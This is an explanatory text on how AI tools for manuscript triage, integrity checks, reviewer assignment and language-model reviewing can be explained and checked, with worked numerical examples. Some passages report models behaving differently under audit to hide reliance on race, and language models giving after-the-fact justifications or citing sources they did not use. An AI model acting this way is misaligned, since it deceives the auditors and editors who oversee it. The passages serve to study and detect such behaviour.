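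The office can also restrict detailed records to the points where somebody exercises judgement: choosing the tool, setting a threshold, rewriting the instructions, forming a first view, and accepting or overruling a recommendation. Editors then don't have to record every click, and an investigator has far less to read. Cobbe and colleagues propose a broader scope that also covers the points where technical components process data. The broader scope matters because a vendor may replace the model without anybody at the journal choosing the change or noticing it. A log of human decisions alone would miss this, so even the shortest entry should include the model version and the configuration digest.

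## How can a score, a flag or a suggested reviewer be explained?

A complete log entry shows that an editor saw the number 34, but it doesn't include the reasons for that number. Editors and authors need those reasons, and in *Using AI for decision support*, a talk on software in editorial decisions, Ibo van de Poel adds that developers need them to find spurious correlations. How fully software can provide the reasons depends on what it recommends. A triage score condenses many features of one manuscript. An integrity flag often points to something an editor can look at, while a suggested reviewer may come from a calculation covering thousands of other manuscripts.

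### Scores that an editor can read

The psychology journal's first tool added up three weighted components, and the editor of the sleep manuscript could follow every step of the sum. A model is readable when a person can work out its output by hand from its inputs. Examples include a short points table and a small decision tree, which is a set of branching questions such as whether the scope figure is below 30. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't be unfaithful to the model.

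However, a sum with 400 terms is too long to read in practice, and even a short sum may have opaque components. For example, the sleep manuscript's scope figure of 20 came from a text comparison that the editor could not have done by hand, and the mistake about "consolidation" was in that comparison.

Even a simple sum can be explained in more than one way. The sleep manuscript got 10 points for scope, 15 for reporting and 9 for language, so reporting contributed the most. Suppose the journal's average submission gets 60 for scope, 60 for reporting and 70 for language, for a total of 62. The sleep manuscript is 28 points below that average, and scope accounts for 20 of those points, reporting for 3 and language for 5. Both breakdowns are correct, but the first compares the manuscript with a score of zero and the second with a typical submission. An editor who wonders why the score is so low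 needs the second. The point of comparison is called the baseline, and it causes much more trouble in complicated models.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models from the start when much depends on the outcome. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and the person who relies on it can't tell which. Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate, writing that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features.

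Her argument applies well to a triage tool that works from a table of scope, reporting and language figures. It applies less well to a model that reads the whole manuscript, because individual words are not meaningful features in her sense. A vendor could use a language model to extract the figures and a readable sum to combine them, but the extraction would then be opaque. This is still an improvement, because an editor can check "no sample size reported" against the manuscript but can't check a bare score of 34 that way.

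### Dividing a score among its features

When the model is not readable, an analyst can still use feature attribution to estimate how much each feature contributed to its output. The best-known version adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's gains fairly among its members.

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a manuscript deserves review from two features, scope fit and reference quality. With neither feature, it gives 0.30. With scope fit alone it gives 0.50, with reference quality alone 0.40, and with both 0.80. Together, the features raise the estimate by 0.50. Each feature's contribution to that rise depends on which is added first, so Shapley's rule averages the contribution over every order.

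| Order | Added by scope fit | Added by reference quality |
|---|---|---|
| Scope fit first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Reference quality first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The attributions are 0.30 and 0.20, which sum to the rise of 0.50, so they are easy to display as two bars beside the score.

The bars do not show how the features interact, though. Separately, scope fit adds 0.20 and reference quality adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 of the 0.50 increase appears only when a manuscript has both, and the rule divides it equally between them. A second model might give 0.60 for scope fit alone, 0.50 for reference quality alone, 0.30 for neither and 0.80 for both. Its attributions would also be 0.30 and 0.20. If the journal sends papers to review at 0.55 or above, a manuscript with scope fit but without good references would score 0.50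 and fail under the first model, but score 0.60 and pass under the second. An editor who saw only the bars could not tell whether a manuscript with both features needed the good references to pass.

The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. Two features have four combinations, but twenty have more than a million, so software usually estimates the averages from a sample. As a result, two runs on the same manuscript may rank the features differently.

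### Why attributions disagree

Different attribution methods often rank the features of the same prediction differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlations between methods that people treat as interchangeable were below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The paper also cites a proof that no method can have three attractive properties at once. One of these is completeness, the property that made 0.30 and 0.20 sum to 0.50.

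Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. One common method measures how much the output would move if a feature changed very slightly, while Shapley's rule calculates the feature's share of the output. If a manuscript's language figure is already 95, one more point may change nothing, even though good language accounts for much of the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, at the same level of detail and against the same baseline, before treating a difference as a fault. If one method gives different rankings on repeated runs with identical settings, that method is unstable.

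*GRANITE* (2026) shows that explanations can disagree when features tend to occur together, even if the model simply adds the features up. Suppose a triage model uses only the reporting figure, and manuscripts in fluent English usually have better reporting. To test the effect of removing that figure, the software has to substitute another value. If it uses figures from manuscripts chosen at random, language gets no credit, because the model never uses it. If it uses figures from manuscripts with similar language, language gets some credit, because it helps to predict the missing figure. An author who suspects that the tool penalised her English could therefore get either answer from competent analysts. She probably wants to know both what the model used, which the first answer tells her, and whether people who write as she does tend to get lower scores, which the second tells her.

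Images raise the same difficulty, because an analyst who hides a region has to decide what to put in its place. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of software that detects floods in satellite radar images, examines how such choices affect the result within a single method. Anyone who removes a sentence from an abstract to see how a score changes has to make the same choice.

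Other disagreements come from the models rather than the methods. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the comparisons, at least one of the three most important features differed between the two models, and in 8.0% all three did. On census data, sex was sometimes among the top three features for logistic regression, which is a weighted sum, but not for a model built from many decision trees. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would have flagged one model and cleared the other, although both made the same prediction. So if a vendor's new model recommends the same rejections as the old one, the journal still can't assume that it relies on the same features.

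A dishonest vendor could also make the attributions look harmless. Attribution software typically runs the model on artificial inputs, such as a manuscript with some features swapped, and these often look unlike any real submission. A model that detects them can use harmless features for the artificial inputs and different ones for real submissions. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this against two popular attribution methods in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built classifiers that relied on race for real cases and on irrelevant features for artificial ones, and the attributions often failed to reveal the use of race.

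An attribution is therefore useful as a lead, because it can direct an editor to a word or figure to check against the manuscript, as happened with "consolidation". It is weak evidence that a tool is unbiased, especially when the vendor chose the method and the baseline. A journal that shows attributions to its editors should log the method and its settings with each result, since other settings can produce a different list for the same model.

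### What would have changed the score

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The sleep manuscript needed six more points to reach the threshold of 40. A scope figure of 32 instead of 20 would have supplied them, as would a reporting figure of 70 instead of 50 or a language figure of 75 instead of 45. For an opaque model, an analyst can search for such changes by running the model on altered copies of the input.

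People outside computer science already know counterfactual explanations from banking. Participants at a COPE forum in November 2019 discussed loan applicants who learn that a higher income might have secured the loan, and suggested that journals could tell authors something similar, though they acknowledged that this would not be the full explanation. Counterfactuals also partly avoid the problem of commercial secrecy, because a vendor can release one without publishing the model.

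The sleep manuscript has at least three counterfactuals, and whoever selects one decides what the author will believe went wrong. If the journal mentions only the language figure, she may pay for an English edit when the real problem was a faulty judgement of scope. She also can't act on some counterfactuals. If she tested 40 participants and the grant has ended, it doesn't help her to learn that a study with 400 would have passed.

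Other counterfactuals are too easy to act on. If a language edit would lift a manuscript over the threshold, its author can raise the score without improving the research. Van de Poel warns that people will try to game an editorial system once they understand it, and that attempts to prevent this may conflict with accountability and explainability. The conflict is worst when a score depends on things that authors can change easily. It is less serious when the counterfactual is "report how you chose the sample size", because following it improves the paper even if the author only wants a higher score.

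His more basic objection is that most methods explain what caused an output, while an editorial decision must be justified by reasons. The sleep manuscript did score low because it used "consolidation" instead of "memory", but that was no reason to reject it. The explanation helped the editor because it revealed a bad reason. Only experiments can show whether people generally notice bad reasons when software displays them.

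### An integrity flag and its error rate

Software that looks for duplicated images compares regions within and between figures, and it can often recognise a region that has been rotated, flipped or resized. If it marks two matching areas in figure 3, the editor can enlarge and compare them herself without needing to know how the program found the match. She can also check the results of a text-matching program herself if it displays the overlapping passages.

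The marked region shows the editor that two areas match, but not why. The author may have legitimately reused a control image and said so in the caption, or pasted in the wrong file. To find out, the editor needs the original images and the author's answer. Participants in the COPE forum likewise thought that rejecting a paper merely because a certain percentage of it overlaps with another was a misuse of text matching.

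Other flags give the editor much less to check. A warning that a paper has an 87% probability of coming from a paper mill may rest on a combination of email addresses, citation patterns and phrases, none of which is suspicious alone. The COPE forum noted that it may be impossible to know what triggered a flag. Hong Zhou, then at the publisher Wiley, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen (2025) that editors need to understand why a tool recommends something and that current systems often fail to explain this meaningfully.

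The editor also needs to know how often such flags are wrong. Suppose a journal screens 1,000 manuscripts, of which 20 (2%) contain manipulated images. If the software detects 90% of the manipulated manuscripts and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 honest ones, it flags 18 manipulated manuscripts and 49 honest ones. Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27%, are correct.

This surprises many people, because "detects 90%" sounds like "right 90% of the time". The first figure is the share of manipulated papers that get a flag, and the second is the share of flagged papers that are manipulated. If *p* is the share of manuscripts with manipulated images, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are right is

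*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Manipulated | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 2% | 100% | 5% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 180 | 40 | 82% |

Perfect detection would hardly make flags more reliable, because nearly all the unreliability comes from false alarms on the large number of honest manuscripts. A lower false-alarm rate would help a great deal. The last row could describe a special issue targeted by a paper mill, where the same software with the same settings produces mostly correct flags. A vendor therefore can't say how reliable a flag is without knowing something about the journal that will use the software.

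The same arithmetic quantifies the fairness conflict facing a buyer of a paper-mill detector. If 2% of submissions from one country are fraudulent and 10% from another, and the detector has the same error rates for both, 27% of flags will be correct for the first country and 67% for the second. An honest author from either country has the same 5% chance of being flagged. But an editor who learns that flags are correct more often for the second country may treat every flagged author from there with more suspicion, including the one-third who did nothing wrong.

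False alarms also accumulate across tools. Zhou counted more than 50 vendors of integrity tools and reported that many products now combine signals from several of them. If a journal ran five independent checks with a 5% false-alarm rate each, about 23% of honest manuscripts would receive at least one flag. In practice the checks overlap, so the figure would be lower, but an editor who sees a flag should still know how many checks were run.

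Even when only 27% of flags are correct, they are worth having if they are quick to check. Checking the 67 flags at ten minutes each would take about eleven hours and find 18 manipulated papers. A flag that doesn't show the suspect region or passage may take days of correspondence to check, which makes it more tempting to trust the flag without checking.

A journal can measure part of this itself. If it records the outcome of each flag, it can count how many were right. Missed cases are much harder to count. In the example, only two of the 933 unflagged manuscripts were manipulated, so a random check of 100 would probably find neither. It would be more practical to submit test manuscripts with known manipulations and count how many the software catches, although this wouldn't measure how well it catches tricks the testers haven't thought of.

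### Matching one reviewer with one paper

Software that suggests reviewers usually begins by comparing the manuscript with each candidate's publications to produce an affinity score. An older method, TF-IDF, compares the words in the two texts and gives more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection. An editor can understand such a match from the shared words. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) notes that current conference systems use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts on similar subjects get lists that point in similar directions. The software measures how close the directions are, so it can connect "consolidation" with "memory" even if the texts share no words, but an editor can't interpret the individual numbers.

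Software may be able to explain a suggested reviewer well, depending on how it combines the reviewer's publications. *CABAL* (2026), a simulation of a conference, takes the highest similarity between the submission and any one of the reviewer's papers. The software can then show that paper as the reason for the match. However, this rule can favour a reviewer with a single close paper, which may be a side project from years ago. If one reviewer's three papers have similarities of 0.82, 0.30 and 0.25 with the manuscript, and another's have 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58, the first reviewer ranks higher under this rule, whereas the second would rank higher under an average.

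*MERIT* (2026) criticises affinity scores for measuring overall overlap without identifying the expertise a particular paper needs. If the sleep manuscript depends on an unusual statistical model, it needs a statistician, but ranking by overlap will probably produce a list of sleep researchers. *MERIT* instead sets out criteria for a suitable reviewer of each paper and weights them by importance. An editor could dispute a criterion much more easily than a similarity score of 0.82.

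Some vendors already offer journals explanations. In *AI Ethics Framework in Peer Review*, Ruchayskiy (2025) writes that an editor who receives a ranked list should also see the rationale for the ranking, the candidates' relevant publications, their research connections and a check for conflicts. He heads Prophy, which sells such a tool. He reports that mismatches at one client fell from 8% to 2%, but does not give enough detail to assess this result.

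Sometimes a poor match has nothing to do with the similarity model, so an attribution for the score would not explain it. Reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning complained that their lists of papers to choose from were far outside their field. The organisers said these reviewers had probably joined as replacements after the conference computed its affinity scores, and that the lists would improve once it recomputed them.

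### Bids and conflicts of interest

Conferences also ask reviewers to bid on particular papers by stating how much they would like to review them. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AAAI-26 conference combined bids and affinity by raising the affinity score, a number between 0 and 1, to a power that depends on the bid. A power below 1 increases the score, and a power above 1 lowers it. The last column of the table shows the result for an affinity of 0.5.

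| Bid | Power | Final score if affinity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Willing | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| In a pinch | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Not entered | 1 | 0.50 |
| Not willing | 20 | almost 0 |

An eager reviewer with an affinity of 0.5 therefore ranks above a reviewer with an affinity of 0.8 who entered no bid. An author told only that her reviewer had a score of 0.84 would naturally assume that it measured expertise, when much of it came from the reviewer's eagerness. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* observes that the influence of bids also makes them worth manipulating, since a reviewer can use one to get assigned to a friend's paper.

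The formula varies between venues, which affects what an explanation has to cover. NeurIPS added the bid to the affinity score in 2024. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that this had matched some reviewers with papers for which they had zero affinity, because they had bid "Very High". This could not happen under the AAAI-26 formula, since zero raised to any of these powers is still zero. AAAI-26 also changed its formula partway through. The organisers realised that text similarity did not fully capture subject areas, so in the second phase they based the content score 70% on text similarity and 30% on subject match. A pair with a text similarity of 0.6 and a subject match of 0.2 would have had a content score of 0.60 in the first phase and 0.48 in the second.

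Conflicts of interest rule out some pairings of reviewer and paper. The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook lists as conflicts family members, doctoral supervisors and students, co-authors of research articles from the last three years, and people with a shared affiliation during that time. A person may also declare another serious conflict and make it visible only to the program chairs, who run the review process. The conference may therefore have promised to keep secret why a particular expert did not review a paper.

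### When the reason lies in another paper

Once every permitted pair of paper and reviewer has a score, the software assigns reviewers to papers. The standard method chooses the set of assignments with the highest total score, while giving each paper the required number of reviewers and excluding conflicts of interest. It also limits how many papers each reviewer can receive, because otherwise the same few people would receive hundreds.

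Take two papers and two reviewers, with one paper for each reviewer.

| | Paper P1 | Paper P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer R1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reviewer R2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If R1 reviews P1, then R2 has to review P2, and the total is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. If R1 reviews P2 and R2 reviews P1, the total is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. The software chooses the second assignment, so P1 gets its weaker match.

Suppose P1's author asks why she didn't get R1. An attribution for R2's score of 0.7 could list every word that P1 shares with R2's publications, but that wouldn't answer her question, because R1 had a higher score. R1 went to P2 because moving R1 to P1 would improve P1's match by 0.2 but worsen P2's by 0.6. An explanation has to include that comparison, and the conference can give it to the author without naming R1 or the other paper.

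Area chairs need the comparison too, because many venues let them adjust assignments. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for conferences on language technology, asks them in its *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* to check that at least one reviewer has finished postgraduate study and that the reviewers come from different institutions and places. These are sensible checks that catch errors in the data, and the guidelines mention a bug that once set the seniority marker wrongly for some reviewers. But an area chair who sees only the scores for P1 might replace R2 with R1, thinking this corrects a mistake, and leave P2 with a reviewer who knows little about it.

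At a real conference, the chain is much longer than two papers. AAAI-26 matched 22,495 papers with a pool of 24,854 reviewers in its first phase, and each phase took up to half an hour to compute. Recomputing everything for each complaint would be impractical, but software could quickly test single swaps, which would explain many assignments, though not all. Journals have an easier task because an editor usually seeks reviewers for one manuscript at a time and can interpret the ranking without considering other manuscripts.

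### Assignment by lottery

Reviewers who know a fixed assignment rule can adjust their bids to get particular papers, either to help a friend or to block work they dislike. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed limiting the probability that any given reviewer is assigned any given paper. The software first finds the probabilities that give the highest expected total similarity between reviewers and their assigned papers within that limit. It then uses those probabilities to draw a random assignment that keeps each reviewer's workload within bounds.

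With the two papers above and a limit of 50%, the software has to choose with equal probability between the assignments that total 1.5 and 1.1. The expected total is 1.3, or 87% of the best. With a limit of 90%, it chooses the better assignment nine times in ten, and the expected total is 1.46, or 97%. On data reconstructed from a 2018 machine-learning conference, Jecmen and colleagues kept 90.8% of the maximum total with a limit of 50%. A large conference loses less than this example because most papers have several suitable reviewers.

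Under this method, the full explanation of an assignment includes chance. R2 reviewed P1 because the pair had a probability of one half and the draw selected it. An author may find this explanation unsatisfactory, but it is exact, and an auditor can verify it if the conference recorded the probabilities and the draw.

Assigning reviewers by lottery also makes it safer to publish the records. If a conference released its scores and a fixed assignment rule, anyone could work out who had reviewed each paper, whereas with a lottery they could work out only the probabilities. The protection depends on the maximum probability allowed for any assignment. NeurIPS introduced a lottery in 2024 with a maximum of 0.90, and kept 98% of the highest possible total score. Xu and colleagues report that the most likely reviewer for a paper had an average probability of 0.86, so someone with access to the probabilities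 could identify one reviewer of a typical paper with considerable confidence. The same maximum also gives a dishonest reviewer up to a 90% chance of getting the paper she wants.

*A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes several other aims in the method behind AAAI-26. The method rewards choosing reviewers from different regions. It penalises assigning past co-authors to the same paper, and assigning two people to review each other's work when they have bid for it. In the conference's first phase, the standard method would have put 1,028 pairs of co-authors on the same paper and produced 950 reciprocal arrangements. The new method produced 158 such pairs and no reciprocal arrangements, and kept 97.2% of the best total. In a test by the organisers, removing the regional reward raised the total by only 0.8%.

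These are good results with only a small drawback, but the penalties add to the possible reasons why a reviewer was or wasn't suggested. A well-matched expert may not have been assigned a paper because another reviewer lived in the same region or had once written an article with her. Somebody also chose the strength of each penalty, as with a triage threshold.

### Testing the rule as a whole

These percentages all measure total scores, and a high total means good reviews only if the scores predict good reviews. Organisers have usually chosen the formula by looking at a few assignments and adjusting the numbers until the assignments seemed reasonable. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, realised that lotteries allow a better test. Because chance decided some assignments, a conference can use its records to estimate how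 a different rule would have performed.

Suppose a workshop has ten sets of papers and reviewers like the one above, with a 50% limit. In five sets the lottery picks the assignment with the higher total, and those ten reviewers rate their expertise at 3.4 on average. In the other five sets the average is 3.0, so the overall average is 3.2. A rule without a lottery would always have picked the assignment with the higher total. To estimate the average under that rule, the analyst weights each review by its probability under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one. The first ten reviews get a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2 and the others get 0. The weighted sum of the ratings, divided by the total of 20 reviews, gives an estimate of 3.4.

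Saveski and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 workshop on privacy, with 95 papers and 35 reviewers, and to the 2022 AAAI conference, with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers. At the workshop, giving text similarity 75% to 90% of the weight and bids the rest led to higher expertise than the equal weights the workshop had used. For AAAI, they compared text similarity with subject areas. Low weights on text similarity made assignments worse, but the effect of raising the weight well above the 75% already in use was unclear. There was some sign that stronger bids helped slightly. The paper's summary, that more weight on text similarity improves reviews, therefore simplifies its results. At both venues, the lottery itself reduced expertise very little.

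The main weakness is that reviewers rated their own expertise and confidence, and someone who knows a subject well can still write a careless review. The method also can't directly assess pairs that had no chance of occurring under the old rule, because there are no reviews from them to weight. For those pairs, the researchers calculated upper and lower bounds. One set assumes that a pair never yields lower expertise than another if its text similarity, bid and subject match are all equal or better. In the observed reviews, this held for about 80% of comparable cases at the workshop and 76% at AAAI, so it is a reasonable approximation with many exceptions.

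P1's author can use this kind of evidence to check whether the rule that gave her R2 tends to find knowledgeable reviewers, but not to learn why she got R2. Evidence about the rule is closer to the justification that van de Poel asks for. To produce it, a conference has to keep the probability of every possible pair, including the pairs it never assigned, because the final list of reviewers does not contain these probabilities.

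## Can a language model's review be traced to its grounds?

Suppose the psychology journal asks a language model to review the sleep manuscript. The model recommends rejection, giving as its reason that the researchers tested one group in the morning and the other in the evening, so time of day could explain the result. The editor can easily check this in the methods section. If it's correct, the criticism is useful, but she still doesn't know why the model recommended rejection. The recommendation may have come from something else, such as the author's clumsy English, and the model may have added a genuine weakness to justify it.

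Tracing a review therefore takes two separate checks. The first is whether the manuscript supports what the review states, which anyone with the manuscript can check. The second is whether the reasons given in the review reflect what produced the recommendation. Careful reading can't settle this, because the cause lies in the model's computation.

### Matching comments with passages

The *Journal of Digital History* publishes articles that combine historical argument with code and data, so a single reviewer may struggle to judge all of an article. Guérard, Almasi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Interactive Evidence-RAG Peer-Review Workspace for the Journal of Digital History*, describe a prototype that helps the journal's editors check review comments against the article. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and a language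 model works from them. The prototype works as follows:

1. Software converts the article into plain text and tries to preserve its sections.
2. It splits each review into separate comments.
3. It cuts the article into short passages and computes an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each one.
4. For each comment, it retrieves five passages with similar embeddings.
5. A language model receives the comment, the five passages and some instructions. It labels the comment as supported, partially supported or not supported, or reports insufficient evidence.
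6. The editor sees the comment, the passages, the label and a confidence score, and records a verdict on the label. The system stores this verdict separately from the model's output.

The model never receives the whole article, which limits how much confidential text leaves the journal's files. But it also can't take account of anything outside the five passages. If a reviewer writes that the author never explained how she chose her newspapers, and the search missed the footnote where she did, the model may wrongly support the reviewer.

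Editors judged the model's output for 80 comments about three articles. They rated it correct for 56 comments (70.0%) and mostly correct for another 13, or 86.2% combined. They rated it partly correct for three and incorrect for eight. The paper doesn't say whether people or models wrote the comments, though the method works the same way for both.

These results are encouraging, but the test was very small. If the 80 comments were independent, the true rate of correct outputs could plausibly be between 59% and 79%. Comments on the same article are probably not independent, which would make that range wider. The rate varied from 62.5% for one article to 81.2% for another. The editors could also see the model's label when they judged it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

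Guérard and colleagues call the system a research prototype and list several limitations. It can divide unusual PDFs wrongly, and the search sometimes missed evidence that the editors needed. Some comments combined a question, a claim and a suggestion, and the software should have split them further. Many suggestions can't be checked. If a reviewer recommends a comparison with French newspapers, nothing in the article can show whether that is a good idea.

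The search also favoured code over other parts of the articles. Of the 400 passages it retrieved, 199 were from code and only 28 from results sections. This mix may suit a comment about a program, but it is a poor basis for judging one about historical interpretation.

### What the confidence score measures

The workspace gives each output a confidence score between 0 and 1, to help editors decide where to look first:

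Confidence = 0.15*R* + 0.25*M* + 0.45*E* + 0.15*S*

*R* is retrieval strength, the average similarity between the comment and the retrieved passages. *E* is evidence specificity, or how directly the passages address the comment, and *S* is the share of the article's sections that the passages come from. *M* is model support strength, which the paper defines both as how strongly the model judges that the passages support the comment and as the model's confidence in its label. If the model is certain that the passages do not support a comment, *M* should be low under the first definition and high under the second.

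The paper does not list values of *M*, but it gives the averages of everything else in the formula. Because the formula is a weighted sum, it applies to averages as well as to single comments, so anyone can solve it for *M*. For the supported comments, the other three parts add up to

0.15 × 0.724 + 0.45 × 0.925 + 0.15 × 0.528 = 0.604,

which gives *M* = (0.837 − 0.604) / 0.25 = 0.93. The last column of the table contains the results of this calculation, which are not figures that Guérard and colleagues report.

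| Label | Comments | Confidence | *R* | *E* | *S* | *M*, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 13 | 0.837 | 0.724 | 0.925 | 0.528 | 0.93 |
| Partially supported | 32 | 0.685 | 0.740 | 0.691 | 0.542 | 0.73 |
| Not supported | 33 | 0.463 | 0.615 | 0.198 | 0.388 | 0.89 |
| Insufficient evidence | 2 | 0.387 | 0.615 | 0.075 | 0.200 | 0.92 |

*M* is almost as high for "not supported" as for "supported", so it appears to measure the model's confidence in its label. But the total score falls from 0.837 to 0.463, and evidence specificity accounts for about 87% of the drop. The total score therefore tracks how well the passages support the comment more than how confident the model is in its label.

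An editor could easily read "Not supported, confidence 0.46" as a near-even guess, although the model's confidence in such labels averages about 0.89. Even if *M* were 1, a typical "not supported" comment would score only 0.49. An editor who looked only at high-confidence outputs would therefore skip most of the cases where a reviewer may have claimed something that the article doesn't support. The workspace also displays the components, so a careful editor can avoid the mistake, but two separate numbers would be clearer than a total.

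The low scores can reasonably be defended. "Not supported" can mean that the article contradicts the comment or that the search found nothing relevant. An average specificity of 0.198 suggests that the second is common, and an editor should be cautious about a verdict based on finding nothing. But the system has a separate label for insufficient evidence, and the model used it only twice.

The paper doesn't break down the editors' verdicts by score, so it is unknown whether outputs with higher scores are more likely to be correct. The three articles don't show a clear pattern. The one with the lowest average confidence, 0.569, had 71.9% of its outputs judged correct, while another with an average of 0.630 had 62.5%. Guérard and colleagues say the weights still need testing.

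### Showing what the model left out

A review can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. If it criticises the sleep study for testing the groups at different times but omits the author's second experiment, run to rule out an effect of timing, looking up the criticism will only confirm it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that also looks for omissions. They designed it for questions about scientific papers, but peer review has the same problem.

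PaperTrail uses a language model to extract every claim from the source papers, then finds sentences that may support each claim. When a user asks a question, one model answers it and another breaks the answer into claims. The system then pairs these with equivalent claims in the papers. The user sees which claims in the answer have a match and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out.

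The display can show only the claims that the system extracts. In tests, the system recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked in biomedical abstracts, but 62% of those in a second dataset, whose claims came from an older language model. If the system never extracted a claim, it can't report that the claim was omitted. Users also can't easily tell whether a claim lacks a match because the answer is wrong or because the system missed the evidence.

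Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers at NASA. Each researcher edited two texts that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They edited one with PaperTrail and the other with an interface that linked sentences in the model's answers to source passages. In the table, trust is on a scale from 1 to 7, and reliance is the similarity between the original and edited texts, where 1 means the participant changed nothing.

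| Measure | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance on its text | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in their own edits | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

PaperTrail made people more wary of the model, but they still kept about as much of its text. More than half of them mentioned a lack of time. They had about 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to respond to a new question. Some also found the screen cluttered.

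The result is less discouraging than it looks. Nobody assessed the edited texts, so the participants may have made better edits without making more of them, and a study of 26 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants may have left text alone because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of problems.

### Letting software do the checking

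Checking every comment by hand takes time, and software might be able to do it instead. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They count a claim in a review as hallucinated if the paper under review contradicts it or doesn't support it. They had a language model insert such claims into human reviews from two machine-learning conferences, for example by changing a number or inventing a missing comparison.

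Existing fact-checking programs were nearly useless for deciding whether a whole review contained a false claim. None scored above 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A general-purpose language model given retrieved passages and worked examples did much better on single sentences, classifying 82% correctly. Reviews are hard to check because they mix facts with opinions, and the evidence for one claim may be spread across the methods, a table and an appendix. Lin and colleagues also trained a detector on their own data, and it found every hallucinated claim that experts had marked in real reviews. The detection rate doesn't measure how many sound criticisms the detector would also flag.

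Another approach is to make the model collect its evidence while it reviews. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a model to keep a log as it reads a manuscript. The log contains claims from the paper, open questions and notes, each with the section it came from. The model uses the log to decide what to read next, and revises entries when it finds new evidence. It must cite log entries for every strength and weakness in the final review, and the software rejects any point that cites no entry or one that doesn't exist.

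Two human reviewers checked 120 points from 30 of these reviews. The cited log entries supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the entries accurately reflected the manuscript. Overall, 84.2% of the points passed both checks. Most errors came from the model misreading the manuscript, for example by taking a number from the wrong column of a table. An editor who compared the review only with its log would miss most of these errors, so she also needs to check the log against the manuscript.

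A well-supported review can also miss many errors. When Fang and colleagues ran the model on 115 papers that each contained a planted logical error, its reviews mentioned 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best competing method. In some cases, the model had recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review, so the log may be worth reading as well as the review.

Models have probably become better at supporting their criticisms. *CLAIMCHECK* (2025) found that even the leading models of its time struggled to give specific criticism grounded in the paper under review. The tests differ too much to show how large the improvement is, and they all use papers from machine learning, where public reviews are plentiful.

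### Citing a passage without using it

A link to a passage shows an editor where to check a statement, but it doesn't establish that the passage led the model to write the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates this with a question about the capital of Germany. A model can answer "Berlin" from its training, then find a document that supports this and cite it. The citation is correct, but the answer did not depend on the document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that such citations make an answer look more credible than it is.

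Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a model can be made to cite irrelevant text. They gave a model questions, each with five passages. When asked who played the Joker in a Batman film, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

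The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% of cases on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained with rewards for correct answers did about as badly. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so this kind of training evidently does little to make citations faithful.

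The model may have used the four planted words, in which case the new citation would be faithful to a worthless source and do little to reassure an editor. The model was also small, with 7 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the systems that journals use.

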